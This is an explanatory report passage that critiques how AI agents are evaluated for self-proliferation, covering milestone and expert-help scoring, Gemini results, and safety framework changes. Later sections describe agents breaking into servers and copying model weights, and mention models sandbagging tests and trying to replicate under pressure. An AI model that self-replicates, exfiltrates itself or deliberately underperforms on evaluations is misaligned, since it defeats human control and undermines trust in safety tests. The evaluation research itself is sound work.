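The expert never writes an action, and only chooses among the model's own proposals. Each step works as follows:

1. The model proposes N possible next actions (16 in the original evaluations).
2. The evaluators remove duplicates.
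3. They sort the remaining proposals by the model's own probability, with the most probable first.
4. The expert reads down the list and takes the first action that they expect to make progress.
5. The scaffold carries out that action and shows the model the result, and the next step begins.

Suppose the agent has to install a program. Its most probable proposal misspells the program's name, its second looks up the instructions online, and its third is the correct command. An expert who thinks reading the instructions will help chooses the second.

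A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This favours short actions, so a short, useless command can rank above a long, well-reasoned one. For example, ten tokens at 80% each have a joint probability of 11%, while a hundred tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 0.6%.

Højmark and colleagues see two advantages in the method. It works on tasks that don't divide into milestones, and it can bring out behavior too rare to appear in a few ordinary runs. But it takes a lot of human work, since the expert may have to read 320 proposals to complete one guided run of a 20-step task.

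### From a position on the list to bits

Information theory measures a choice by how improbable it was. Picking out an item that had probability q takes −log2(q) bits, so an item with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. To apply this, the evaluators need a probability for each position on the list before the expert chooses. They used

1/(i(i + 1))

for position i, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These weights can serve as probabilities because they add up to one. Each weight equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so in the sum

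(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …

everything after the first 1 cancels out. The first 16 positions have a total weight of 16/17, and the small remainder belongs to positions beyond the end of the list. Taking −log2 of the weight gives the cost of choosing position i:

log2(i(i + 1)) bits.

| Position chosen | Weight | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 |
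| 5 | 1/30 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.78 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.09 |

Højmark and colleagues call this a reasonable choice of weights. The number of bits rises as the expert goes further down the list, but more slowly than with the simpler weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which would give the sixteenth proposal 16 bits. Engineers use similar schemes to compress lists of whole numbers when they know only that small numbers are more common than large ones.

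However, the weights don't come from any measurement of the model. The first position has a weight of one half at every step, whether the model is almost certain of its first proposal or barely prefers it to the others.

To get the score for a guided run, the evaluators add up the bits from all the steps. Suppose a milestone takes six steps and the expert chooses positions 1, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The cost is

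1 + 1 + 3.58 + 1 + 2.58 + 1 ≈ 10.2 bits.

Each bit halves the implied success rate, so multiplying the weights gives the same result directly:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/1,152.

The method therefore implies that the agent would pass this milestone without help about once in 1,152 attempts. Four of the 10.2 bits come from steps where the expert accepted the model's first proposal.

A pass rate can also be expressed in bits. A milestone that the agent passes in three runs out of ten counts as log2(10/3), or 1.74 bits. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong describes combining milestones, expert choices and human demonstrations into one number, the bits of assistance that an AI needs to solve a task.

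### Scoring a human solution

Sometimes none of the proposals makes progress, and the expert has nothing to choose. The last resort is the human-written golden solution. The evaluators give the model its text and calculate how probable each token was, given everything before it. They then multiply the probabilities:

p ≈ P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token).

The calculation includes every token of the actions and the written reasoning that goes with them. Instructions and tool output count only as context, since the agent doesn't write them.

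The result is the probability that the model would write exactly this solution. The agent's success rate is the total probability of all working solutions, so it is at least the probability of this one, provided that this solution works reliably and the agent runs at the same settings. The success rate can be far higher. Suppose a task involves 30 arbitrary choices, such as whether to name a file "app" or "main", and the model is equally likely to pick either option each time. If every combination works, the agent always succeeds, but the probability that it makes the same 30 choices as the human author is about 1 in a billion, which the evaluators would record as 30 bits.

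The gap is much wider for longer solutions, because nearly every token adds to the bit count. If the model gives each token a probability of 90%, a solution of 1,000 tokens takes 152 bits. At 50% per token, it takes 1,000 bits. Some of these bits have nothing to do with ability. If the human author opened an account with a random password of 12 letters and digits, even a perfect model would need about 71 bits, on average, to reproduce the password.

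This probably explains most of Google DeepMind's very large scores. *Gemma 2* reports totals of more than 11,000 bits over the ten tasks for both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 16 proposals, one expert choice adds at most 8.1 bits, so reaching such a total through choices alone would take more than 1,300 steps, even if the expert picked the last proposal every time.

A lower bound on an agent's chance of success can't support a safety claim, because an agent with a golden-solution score of 1,000 bits can still usually succeed by another route.

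### Trivial steps

Accepting the model's first proposal counts as one bit, so every step adds at least one bit, however easy it is. If a task takes twenty steps and the model's first proposal is always right, the score is 20 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 1,048,576. Højmark and colleagues included a task like this in their experiments, in which the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the method implied a success rate of 0.4%, about what eight one-bit steps would give.

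Højmark and colleagues show that no formula can correct for this by converting bits into realistic success rates. Suppose an easy task has a success rate of 90% and a score of 5 bits, and a hard one has a success rate of 1% and a score of 25 bits. Adding twenty trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its score to 25 bits, but the agent still succeeds about 90% of the time. The formula would then have to convert 25 bits into both 90% and 1%.

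Other weights reduce the problem but don't remove it, as Højmark and colleagues also note. The weights add up to one, so choosing the first position could add no bits only if every other position had a weight of zero, and choosing one of those would then add infinitely many bits. With a weight of 90% on the first position, twenty trivial steps would add 3 bits instead of 20, but choosing any other position would add at least 3.3 bits.

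The argument rules out only formulas that use the total number of bits. Evaluators also know how many steps the run took, and they could subtract one bit for each. In the six-step example, this would leave 4.2 bits and raise the implied success rate from 1 in 1,152 to 1 in 18. But the corrected score would still be unreliable, because a position on the list doesn't show how many of the other proposals would have worked.

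Suppose two agents attempt a six-step task. At each step, all 16 of the first agent's proposals would make progress, while the second agent has only one good proposal, which happens to be at the top. Both score six bits, or zero after the correction. Without help, the first agent would almost always succeed. If the second took a good action one time in 16, it would complete all six steps about once in 17 million attempts.

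Removing duplicates discards more of this information. If a model proposes the same correct command 14 times out of 16, that is good evidence that it would run it about 88% of the time. But after the evaluators remove the copies, the command is one entry on a short list, and choosing it from the top still counts as one bit of expert help.

### The wrong weight

Højmark and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of importance sampling, a standard way of estimating how often a rare event happens. The idea is to draw samples from a process that produces the event more often, and then to count each sample for less. If p(x) is the probability of an outcome x under the original process and q(x) its probability under the altered one, the correct weight is

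w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

For example, someone can estimate how often a fair die shows a six by rolling a loaded die that shows a six half the time. The probability of a six is 1/6 on the fair die and 1/2 on the loaded die, so each six rolled on the loaded die counts as one third of a six.

In expert best-of-N, the model alone is the original process, and the model with an expert is the altered one. Suppose that at some step a share g of the model's actions would make progress, and the expert allows only those, without favouring any of them. The guided model then takes each of those actions 1/g times as often as it would alone, so the correct weight is g. If nearly every action would make progress, the weight should be close to 1, but the method's weight is never more than 1/2.

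The next table compares the two over a range of steps. It assumes 16 different proposals, each with the same chance of being good, and a ranking unrelated to quality. The second column averages over the cases where at least one proposal works.

| Share of actions that make progress (the correct weight) | Average weight under the method | Chance that none of the 16 works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% |
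| 90% | 46.6% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 30.7% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 85.1% |

The weight is too low at easy steps and about right where one action in ten helps. At very hard steps it is too high, because the formula doesn't account for the expert's luck in finding a rare good proposal. This can make an agent look more capable than it is. But most agent tasks probably contain many more easy steps than very hard ones, which would fit the consistent underestimates that Højmark and colleagues measured.

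At the hardest steps, the score also depends heavily on chance. A step takes at most 8.1 bits of help if one of the 16 proposals works, but it may take hundreds if none does, because the evaluators then have to use the golden solution.

Correct weights would not be enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare harmful outputs of language models, describes a problem it calls under-coverage. If the altered process seldom takes routes that the original process takes fairly often, a few samples receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. An expert who always picks sensible actions may never take some of these routes, and weighting cannot account for successes that are missing from the samples. For example, an agent may succeed by trying a bad command, reading the error message and correcting itself, but the expert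 would have skipped the bad command.

Another approach leaves the model's choices alone and changes only where the computing time goes. Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many outputs from the original model and periodically shift computing time toward the unfinished ones that look most likely to lead to the rare event. When they copy an output, the copies share its weight, so the total probability stays correct. They use the model's internal activations, rather than a human expert, to identify promising outputs. The technique gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. Applying it to self-proliferation would also require copying the agent's whole working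 environment, including any accounts it had opened on live websites.

### The expert's judgment

Whether an action "makes progress" is often a matter of opinion. One expert may accept a command that lists the files on the machine, because it is useful to know what is there. Another may see it as a delay and choose the fourth proposal, which starts the installation. The first choice adds 1 bit and the second adds 4.3, so the implied success rates differ tenfold. If the experts disagreed like this at ten steps, their estimates would differ by a factor of ten billion. The first expert may also take more steps, which adds bits and partly offsets the difference.

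The expert also has to predict what will help. A proposal that looks sensible may lead to a dead end twenty steps later, and someone who knows the golden solution may favour actions that resemble it.

The method gives a single number that doesn't reflect any of this uncertainty, whereas evaluators can calculate a credible bound from milestone runs. Repeating the guided runs with several experts would show how much the score varies, but would take several times as much work. Even if the scores fell in a narrow range, that would only show that the experts agreed, and the weights could still be wrong.

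### Bits as a measure of progress between models

These objections matter less if nobody treats the score as a probability. In her July 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong presented the score as initial work on tracking progress. To rank models, the score only has to be lower for more capable ones, so an error that is the same for every model doesn't affect the ranking.

The trivial-step argument compares an easy task with a hard one, but a laboratory that tracks progress gives successive models the same tasks. Suppose an older model needs choices 1, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, for 10.2 bits, and a newer one needs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1, for 7.6. Adding twenty trivial steps to the end of the task would raise the scores to 30.2 and 27.6, but the newer model's score would still be 2.6 bits lower, so the ranking would not change.

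A forecast of when a later model will pass is harder to defend. With the extra steps, the newer model's improvement shrinks from 25% of the score to 9%, although neither model has changed. A trend line extended to zero bits would also end at a value the method can't produce, since even a perfect guided run adds one bit per step.

Fixing the task doesn't solve the trivial-step problem, because agents differ in how finely they divide the work. The ranking is only reliable if the models take the same steps. Suppose the older model finishes a milestone in five large steps, with choices 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, for 7.6 bits. The newer one checks each result and takes twelve steps without needing a correction, for 12 bits, so the better agent gets the worse score. A new scaffold that lets the model run several commands in one action would also change the scores.

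Switching between methods causes jumps in the score. If an agent passes a twenty-step milestone 10% of the time, then in about a third of evaluations it will fail all ten runs, go on to expert help and score at least 20 bits. In the others it will pass at least once and score 3.3 bits or less. The same agent can appear to improve by a factor of more than 100,000 between two evaluations.

Golden-solution scores avoid some of these problems. The text is the same for every model, so the number of steps is fixed and no expert has to judge anything. But the scores may not track ability closely. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) tested another form of the score, average log-probability, on 100 open-weight models. Each model calculated the probability of 500 recorded runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, without acting there itself. The score predicted the models' success rates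 only weakly.

The pattern of probabilities, meaning which actions a model gave high probability in which situations, did predict success. Predictions from this pattern had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The recorded runs came from two language models, so the result might differ for solutions that people wrote. A model's golden-solution score can also get worse while the model improves at a task, if its writing becomes less like a particular person's. The pattern-based method isn't a ready replacement, because it predicts each model's success from the known results of the other 99, and no such results exist for tasks that every agent fails.

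A little evidence supports the bit totals. They rank the three models in *Gemma 2* in the same order as the number of milestones passed, with Gemini 1.5 Pro first, Gemma 2 27B second and Gemini 1.0 Ultra last. But two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six, and these two are related, since experts help when a model fails a milestone. The total also barely changes with a ten-bit improvement in one component if golden solutions contribute thousands of bits, although that improvement implies a thousandfold higher success rate. To track progress, evaluators should report each component separately, along with the number of steps, and rerun older models with the same scaffold and experts.

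*TRACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, measures help without relying on the expert's choices. Its Minimum Hint Rate is the smallest share of a reference solution, counted from the start, that an agent needs to be given to finish at a chosen success rate, such as 90%. Trivial steps affect this measure too. If an agent needs the first five steps of a ten-step solution, its rate is 50%, but adding ten trivial steps to the end would lower it to 25%. However, every agent is measured against the same solution, so a cautious agent isn't penalized for taking smaller steps. This method takes many more runs, because the evaluators have to measure the agent's success rate at each amount of help.

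## What Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 scored, and where later models stand

Google DeepMind published the scores of both Gemini models side by side in *Gemma 2*:

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed from start to finish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tasks with success on every milestone | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Milestones passed | 16 of 45 (36%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| Bits of expert help for all ten tasks | 13,026 | 11,046 |

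Neither model completed a task, but the newer one did better on every other measure. It passed nine more milestones, an increase of 56%, but needed only 15% fewer bits of expert help. If each later model improved by the same amounts, it would take two or three more models to pass all 45 milestones and five or six to bring the bit total to zero. Two data points can't support either forecast, but the laboratory wanted a measure that would predict when a later model passes, and the forecasts from its two candidate measures differ by a factor of 2.5.

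### The milestone scores

A milestone counts once in this table, however often the agent passed it. *Gemma 2* gives no minimum pass rate, but the evaluators turned to expert help only after ten failures, so one success in ten presumably earned the same credit as ten. The count also gives every milestone the same weight, so installing Flask counts as much as a step in implementing a research paper.

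Chance affects the count too. An agent with a 10% chance of passing a milestone on each run has about a 65% chance of passing it at least once in ten runs. If 20 of the 45 milestones were this uncertain, the total would typically vary by about two from one evaluation to the next. An increase of nine is hard to explain by luck, so Gemini 1.5 Pro was probably better at reaching these milestones.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra succeeded on every milestone of one task and Gemini 1.5 Pro on every milestone of two, but neither agent completed any of those tasks from start to finish. Low pass rates on the milestones could explain this. If an agent passes each of a task's three milestones 30% of the time, it has a 2.7% chance of completing the whole task and a 76% chance of failing ten times in ten attempts. With a 50% pass rate at each milestone, it would still fail all ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

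With an 80% pass rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in 1,000 evaluations, so the evaluators would have to suspect that the prepared states had made the later milestones too easy. *Gemma 2* gives no pass rates, so the scores don't show which explanation applies. Either way, passing each step separately is weak evidence that an agent can complete them all in a row.

### Why the bit totals are so large

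Gemini 1.5 Pro's total works out to 1,105 bits per task, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed 198 more. These numbers are not real success rates. Taken as probabilities, they would mean that 1.5 Pro completes an average task less than once in 10^332 attempts and is more than 10^59 times as likely to succeed as 1.0 Ultra. By comparison, failing all forty runs on Implement paper gave an upper bound of 1 in 2,700 on the success rate, which is only about 11 bits.

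Almost all the bits come from milestones the agents never passed. A passed milestone adds at most 3.3 bits, the score for one success in ten runs, so the 25 that Gemini 1.5 Pro passed add at most 83 bits to its total. The 20 it failed average about 550 bits each, compared with about 450 for the 29 that Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed. The average probably rose because the newer model passed the milestones that had needed the least help.

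The published totals don't separate expert choices from golden solutions, but golden solutions probably account for most of the bits. An expert's choice adds only a few bits, whereas a golden solution of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of commands and reasoning) adds 556 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 68%.

This makes the fall of 1,980 bits hard to interpret. If the human solutions totalled 20,000 tokens, raising the probability of each token from 64% to 68% would remove about 1,750 bits, and the agent might still pass no more milestones. The totals follow the milestone count only loosely. The open Gemma 2 27B model passed six more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and its total was 564 bits lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed only three more than Gemma, but its total was a further 1,416 bits lower.

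Although crude, the milestone count is therefore the more informative of the two measures here, because it at least records what the agents did.

### Elicitation and forecasts

In her July 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said that Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within two or three months and scored 20% higher on most tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion tests. These figures are for the laboratory's whole set of dangerous-capability tests, which covers hacking, persuasion and self-reasoning as well as self-proliferation.

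Phuong didn't specify whether she meant percentage points, but the share of self-proliferation milestones passed rose by 20 points. Other results changed by very different amounts. *Gemma 2* reports that the share of challenges solved in InterCode-CTF, a relatively easy hacking set, rose from 37% to 82%, but that neither model solved any of the 13 challenges based on the training site Hack the Box.

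The laboratory had also begun elicitation, or trying to get better results from a model, for example with better prompts and scaffolds. Within a few weeks this raised the scores by about another 30%, more than the change of model had. Phuong gave no separate figure for self-proliferation. If the same gain applied there, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have passed 32 or 33 milestones instead of 25, or as many as 39 if the 30% meant percentage points.

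A gain of that size means that somebody with a few spare weeks could have built a better agent from the same model than the one that earned the published scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains similar evidence from software engineering. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. Historically, even the strongest new model with a minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent.

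Phuong also said that the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where the laboratory would consider radical action justified. She concluded from the steep growth that the laboratory needed harder tests and clear thresholds for acting on the results. The self-proliferation tasks were still hard enough for the agents of 2024, but they tested the steps separately and never the whole sequence.

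The talk also covered forecasts that Google DeepMind collected in late 2023. It asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels. They broadly agreed on short timelines, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some levels. Phuong didn't name the levels, so the dates are not a forecast for self-proliferation in particular.

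By Google's own assessment, a forecast of 2025 would have been too early for Gemini. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model had reached none of Google's critical levels, although it had come close enough to need further assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered the early warning for cyberattacks, and Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google has also rewritten several of the levels since the forecast was made, which makes the forecast harder to score.

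### What became of the autonomy threshold

Self-proliferation became a formal threshold in May 2024, in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose heightened risk without added safeguards. A model would reach "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents".

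Google reasoned that such a model could do harm in many ways and expand its activity without running short of resources. It might be especially hard to stop if well-equipped criminals or states supported it. Google classed these risks as misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model.

Partial progress mattered because of the testing schedule in the first framework. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The early-warning tests had to trigger at least one such interval before a model reached the critical level. That required an estimate of how far a failing model was from succeeding, which milestones and bits were meant to provide.

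Google removed the autonomy level after less than nine months, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). It explained in a footnote that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, it judged that the risk called for no extra restrictions on deployment and that fairly modest protection of the model's weights would be enough.

The new section's two levels, however, concern instrumental reasoning, that is, whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. This differs from self-proliferation, because an agent might rent servers and run copies of itself without being stealthy, and a stealthy model might be unable to earn any money.

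The change is still defensible because a model that runs only on Google's computers can't copy itself elsewhere without getting past the people and programs watching it, so stealth may be the harder requirement. This argument doesn't work for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind had run the self-proliferation tests on one of these, Gemma 2, only months before it dropped the threshold.

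Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version in force since April 2026, has no autonomy level either. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of machine-learning research and misalignment. Stealth and situational awareness now form a "tracked" level, a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches it, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from use inside the company. The framework now addresses replication only indirectly, in a remark that securing the weights also protects against a model "exfiltrating itself".

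Anthropic and OpenAI moved in the same direction. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

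### What Google tests now

The reports on later Gemini models follow the revised framework. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists four areas in which Google's Gemini Team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for critical capabilities: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. The results for Gemini 3 Pro add harmful manipulation. Neither list includes self-proliferation.

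Newer tests have replaced parts of the old test set. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on machine-learning research tasks that take human engineers several hours, and found it substantially below the alert threshold. Instead of the resource and infrastructure tasks, Google tested situational awareness, where the agent solved 3 of 11 challenges, and stealth, where it solved 1 of 4.

In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro did better on single steps than on whole tasks, as the models tested in 2024 had. The agent solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulated a complete attack in several stages. The newer challenges were also harder and more realistic, so the need to chain steps doesn't fully explain the gap. On two of the 11 it solved, the agent found a shortcut the designers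 hadn't intended. Google's experts checked the transcripts and counted both as successes, but they might have counted as failures under a fixed list of milestones.

For the current generation, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again organizes its assessment around the framework, which does not call for a replication test. The report also has a section on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms, which would make any failure harder to interpret.

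The scores for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 never became the long series that Phuong had hoped to plot, and most of the later evidence comes from other organizations. Google DeepMind may still run replication tests without publishing them.

### Later tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute reports that success rates on its own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified versions of what an AI would have to do in reality. Air and colleagues list four areas that the institute's RepliBench benchmark covers: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on other computers and keeping them running there.

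In the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. It warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

One reason for this caution is that RepliBench scores its tasks separately, much as Google DeepMind scored milestones. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts. Nobody had tested whether it could do the steps in one continuous run.

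In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) use a stricter definition, under which a copy has to run and replication has to persist and work in different computing environments. They tested open and commercial models and found significant obstacles, including models losing track of earlier context and making poor decisions when several agents worked together.

The newest results come from complete runs. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported tests in which an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a language model there. They followed each run through eight milestones. The table gives the share of runs that reached the later ones, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

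| Point reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Found the model files | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

OpenAI's models improved just as abruptly. GPT-5 (August 2025) succeeded in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) in none of 85. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, or 33%. It refused another 46, so its rate over all 82 was 15%. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-center chip, also reached 33%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so today's rates are probably higher.

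These runs avoid the problem with prepared states, because the agent reached every milestone through its own work. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every milestone before the last three in every run. Its pass rates at the last three were 86%, 81% and 23%, which multiply to the 16% in the table.

A count of passed milestones can hide large differences in success rate. Each of the three Claude models passed all eight milestones at least once, so they would all have scored 8 of 8 by the measure in *Gemma 2*, but their success rates ranged from 6% to 81%.

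Pass rates would have been a much better warning. Claude Opus 4 found the model files in nearly every run, and its main weakness was copying them. GPT-5 never completed the task but logged in to the server in 45 of 47 runs.

Even a tight upper bound on one model's success rate doesn't carry over to the next model. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts, which, with a uniform prior, gives a 97.5% credible upper bound of 4.2% on its success rate. GPT-5.4 came out four months later, and its success rate was eight times that bound.

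A second round of 114 runs, against a different server, was an exception to the rule that an agent has to pass every milestone in order. In that round, 90 runs (79%) passed the milestone of logging in, but 107 (94%) passed the next one, full control, because this server offered a way around the login. Multiplying separate pass rates would have given an estimate of no more than 79% for reaching full control.

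Air and colleagues made the task easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple weakness, no defenses, and the expensive chips needed to run the copy, and the agent knew the server's address. The Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of an open Qwen model because they had no access to their own. The Qwen agents copied themselves. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a single instruction through a chain of three further machines in under three hours.

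The agents also took over computers instead of paying for them, so they didn't have to earn any money. Google's 2024 threshold, by contrast, described a model that acquires resources and rents its hardware. RepliBench tests obtaining money and computing power, but as separate tasks. Neither evaluation tests the whole sequence from getting money to running a copy.

All these tests measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite a result in which more than half of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 tried to replicate under operational pressure. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts on the Palisade results. They were more worried about criminals using such agents to automate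 known hacking techniques than about an AI acting on its own. Google's original reasoning in 2024 was similar, as it listed autonomy as a misuse risk.

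## Testing the estimates against known success rates

The Gemini agents never completed a task, so there is no measured success rate to compare the estimates with. But evaluators can try the same methods on easier tasks, which an agent completes often enough for them to measure its success rate directly. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues, July 2024) did this with ten tasks. Højmark and colleagues turned the work into a paper that September.

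Multiplying the milestone success rates gave accurate estimates when the agent had to pass every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted as success, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks. The expert best-of-N method was far less accurate.

### The experiment

The agents worked on the tasks by running commands and Python code. In Scavenger hunt, the agent moves through a series of folders and solves a puzzle in each text file to find the next one. In Freon volume, it calculates quantities of a refrigerant under various conditions. In Agent script, the agent edits a simple program, runs it, and edits it again based on the output. Four tasks, including Freon volume, came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants.

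Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the milestone method. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for the other four. The tasks had two to eight milestones each, 32 in total. At each milestone the agent had to submit a result, and a program compared it with the known answer.

The team made 100 complete runs of each task, allowing up to 30 messages per run. They also made 100 runs at each milestone, ten times as many as Google DeepMind did. When a run passed a milestone, they saved its text and the number of messages it had left, so that runs at the next milestone could continue from a randomly chosen saved run. They combined the results using Google DeepMind's formula and uniform priors.

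The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, which they call idealized, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result at every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. This enforces the assumptions of the milestone method. Under outcome grading, only the final answer had to be correct. Outcome grading is closer to what matters for a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up a copy of itself, because the result is the same whatever route the agent takes.

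The table shows seven of the tasks and the average of all ten:

| Task | Success rate, strict grading | Success rate, outcome grading | Milestone estimate | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
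| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Average of all ten | 46.1% | 58.2% | 44.4% | |

Under strict grading, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval for all ten tasks except Agent script. Under outcome grading, the true rate was above the 97.5% bound for seven of the ten.

The "true" rates also come from only 100 runs each, so they can be off by several percentage points. Three of the seven misses are small enough that chance might explain them. The agent solved Collatz sequence 76% of the time against a bound of 75.3%, Marathon pace 25% against 23.2%, and Secret Santa 48% against 39.8%. The other four misses are too large for chance to explain. A valid 97.5% bound should fail for about one task in 40, so four clear failures in ten tasks is far too many.

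### Why the milestone estimates were too low

Outcome grading counts any run that ends with the right answer, while strict grading also requires the run to pass every milestone in order. Across the ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 complete runs ended with the right answer, and 121 of those, about one in five, failed strict grading because they missed a milestone or passed them out of order.

These runs account for most of the error. The milestone estimate averaged 13.8 percentage points below the success rate under outcome grading, but only 1.7 points below the rate under strict grading.

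Højmark and colleagues trace the problem to familiar faults of milestone lists: the agent changes the order, skips or guesses a step, finds an unforeseen method, or passes a milestone in a way the grader doesn't recognize. They don't report how many runs each cause affected, which makes it harder to apply the result to Google DeepMind's evaluations. Google DeepMind's human supervisors could credit a step that the agent had completed but not submitted, but that doesn't help with the other causes if the list of milestones itself is wrong.

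The Freon volume task suggests that reporting problems were common. It has only two milestones, yet 33 of the 91 runs with the right answer failed the strict test. There are few ways to reorder a two-part calculation, so many of these agents probably worked out the intermediate result but didn't submit it as instructed.

"Double then double", the task of repeatedly doubling a number, is a useful control. No run finished the task by a route other than its eight milestones, so the success rate was 96% under both kinds of grading. The milestone estimate was 95.2%. The method can therefore work well over many steps, provided the task has only one route.

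### Why an underestimate is the dangerous error

All these causes lower the estimate, which is the wrong direction for a safety bound. Suppose a laboratory will release a model without extra safeguards if it can show that the agent's success rate on a dangerous task is below 50%. If Scavenger hunt were that task, the milestone bound of 47.7% would allow the release, although the agent succeeds 79% of the time. A bound that was too high would lead to unnecessary tests or safeguards, which take time and money but don't expose people to an ability that the evaluators thought they had ruled out.

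More runs would not solve the problem, because they narrow the interval around the rate for one route and can move the upper bound further below the true success rate. Google DeepMind's ten runs per milestone would have given wider intervals here, but still too narrow to include the true rate. For Freon volume, the upper bound would typically have been around 75% instead of 64.9%, still well below the true rate of 91%.

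The size of the error on self-proliferation tasks is harder to predict. On nine of the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was within about a factor of two of the success rate under outcome grading. An error of that size would hardly matter for a bound of 1 in 2,700. But on Agent script, the only task with a true rate below 20%, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 30.

The milestone method can be expected to make larger errors on harder tasks, because it measures the success rate for only one route, and other routes may account for a larger share of successes. In Scavenger hunt, the agent followed the prescribed route in 46% of runs and succeeded in some other way in 33%, so counting only the prescribed route makes the rate too low by a factor of 1.7. If the agent passed all the milestones of a harder task in order once in 10,000 attempts and found an unforeseen route once in 1,000,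 the milestone estimate would be too low by a factor of 11, even if every milestone rate were exactly right.

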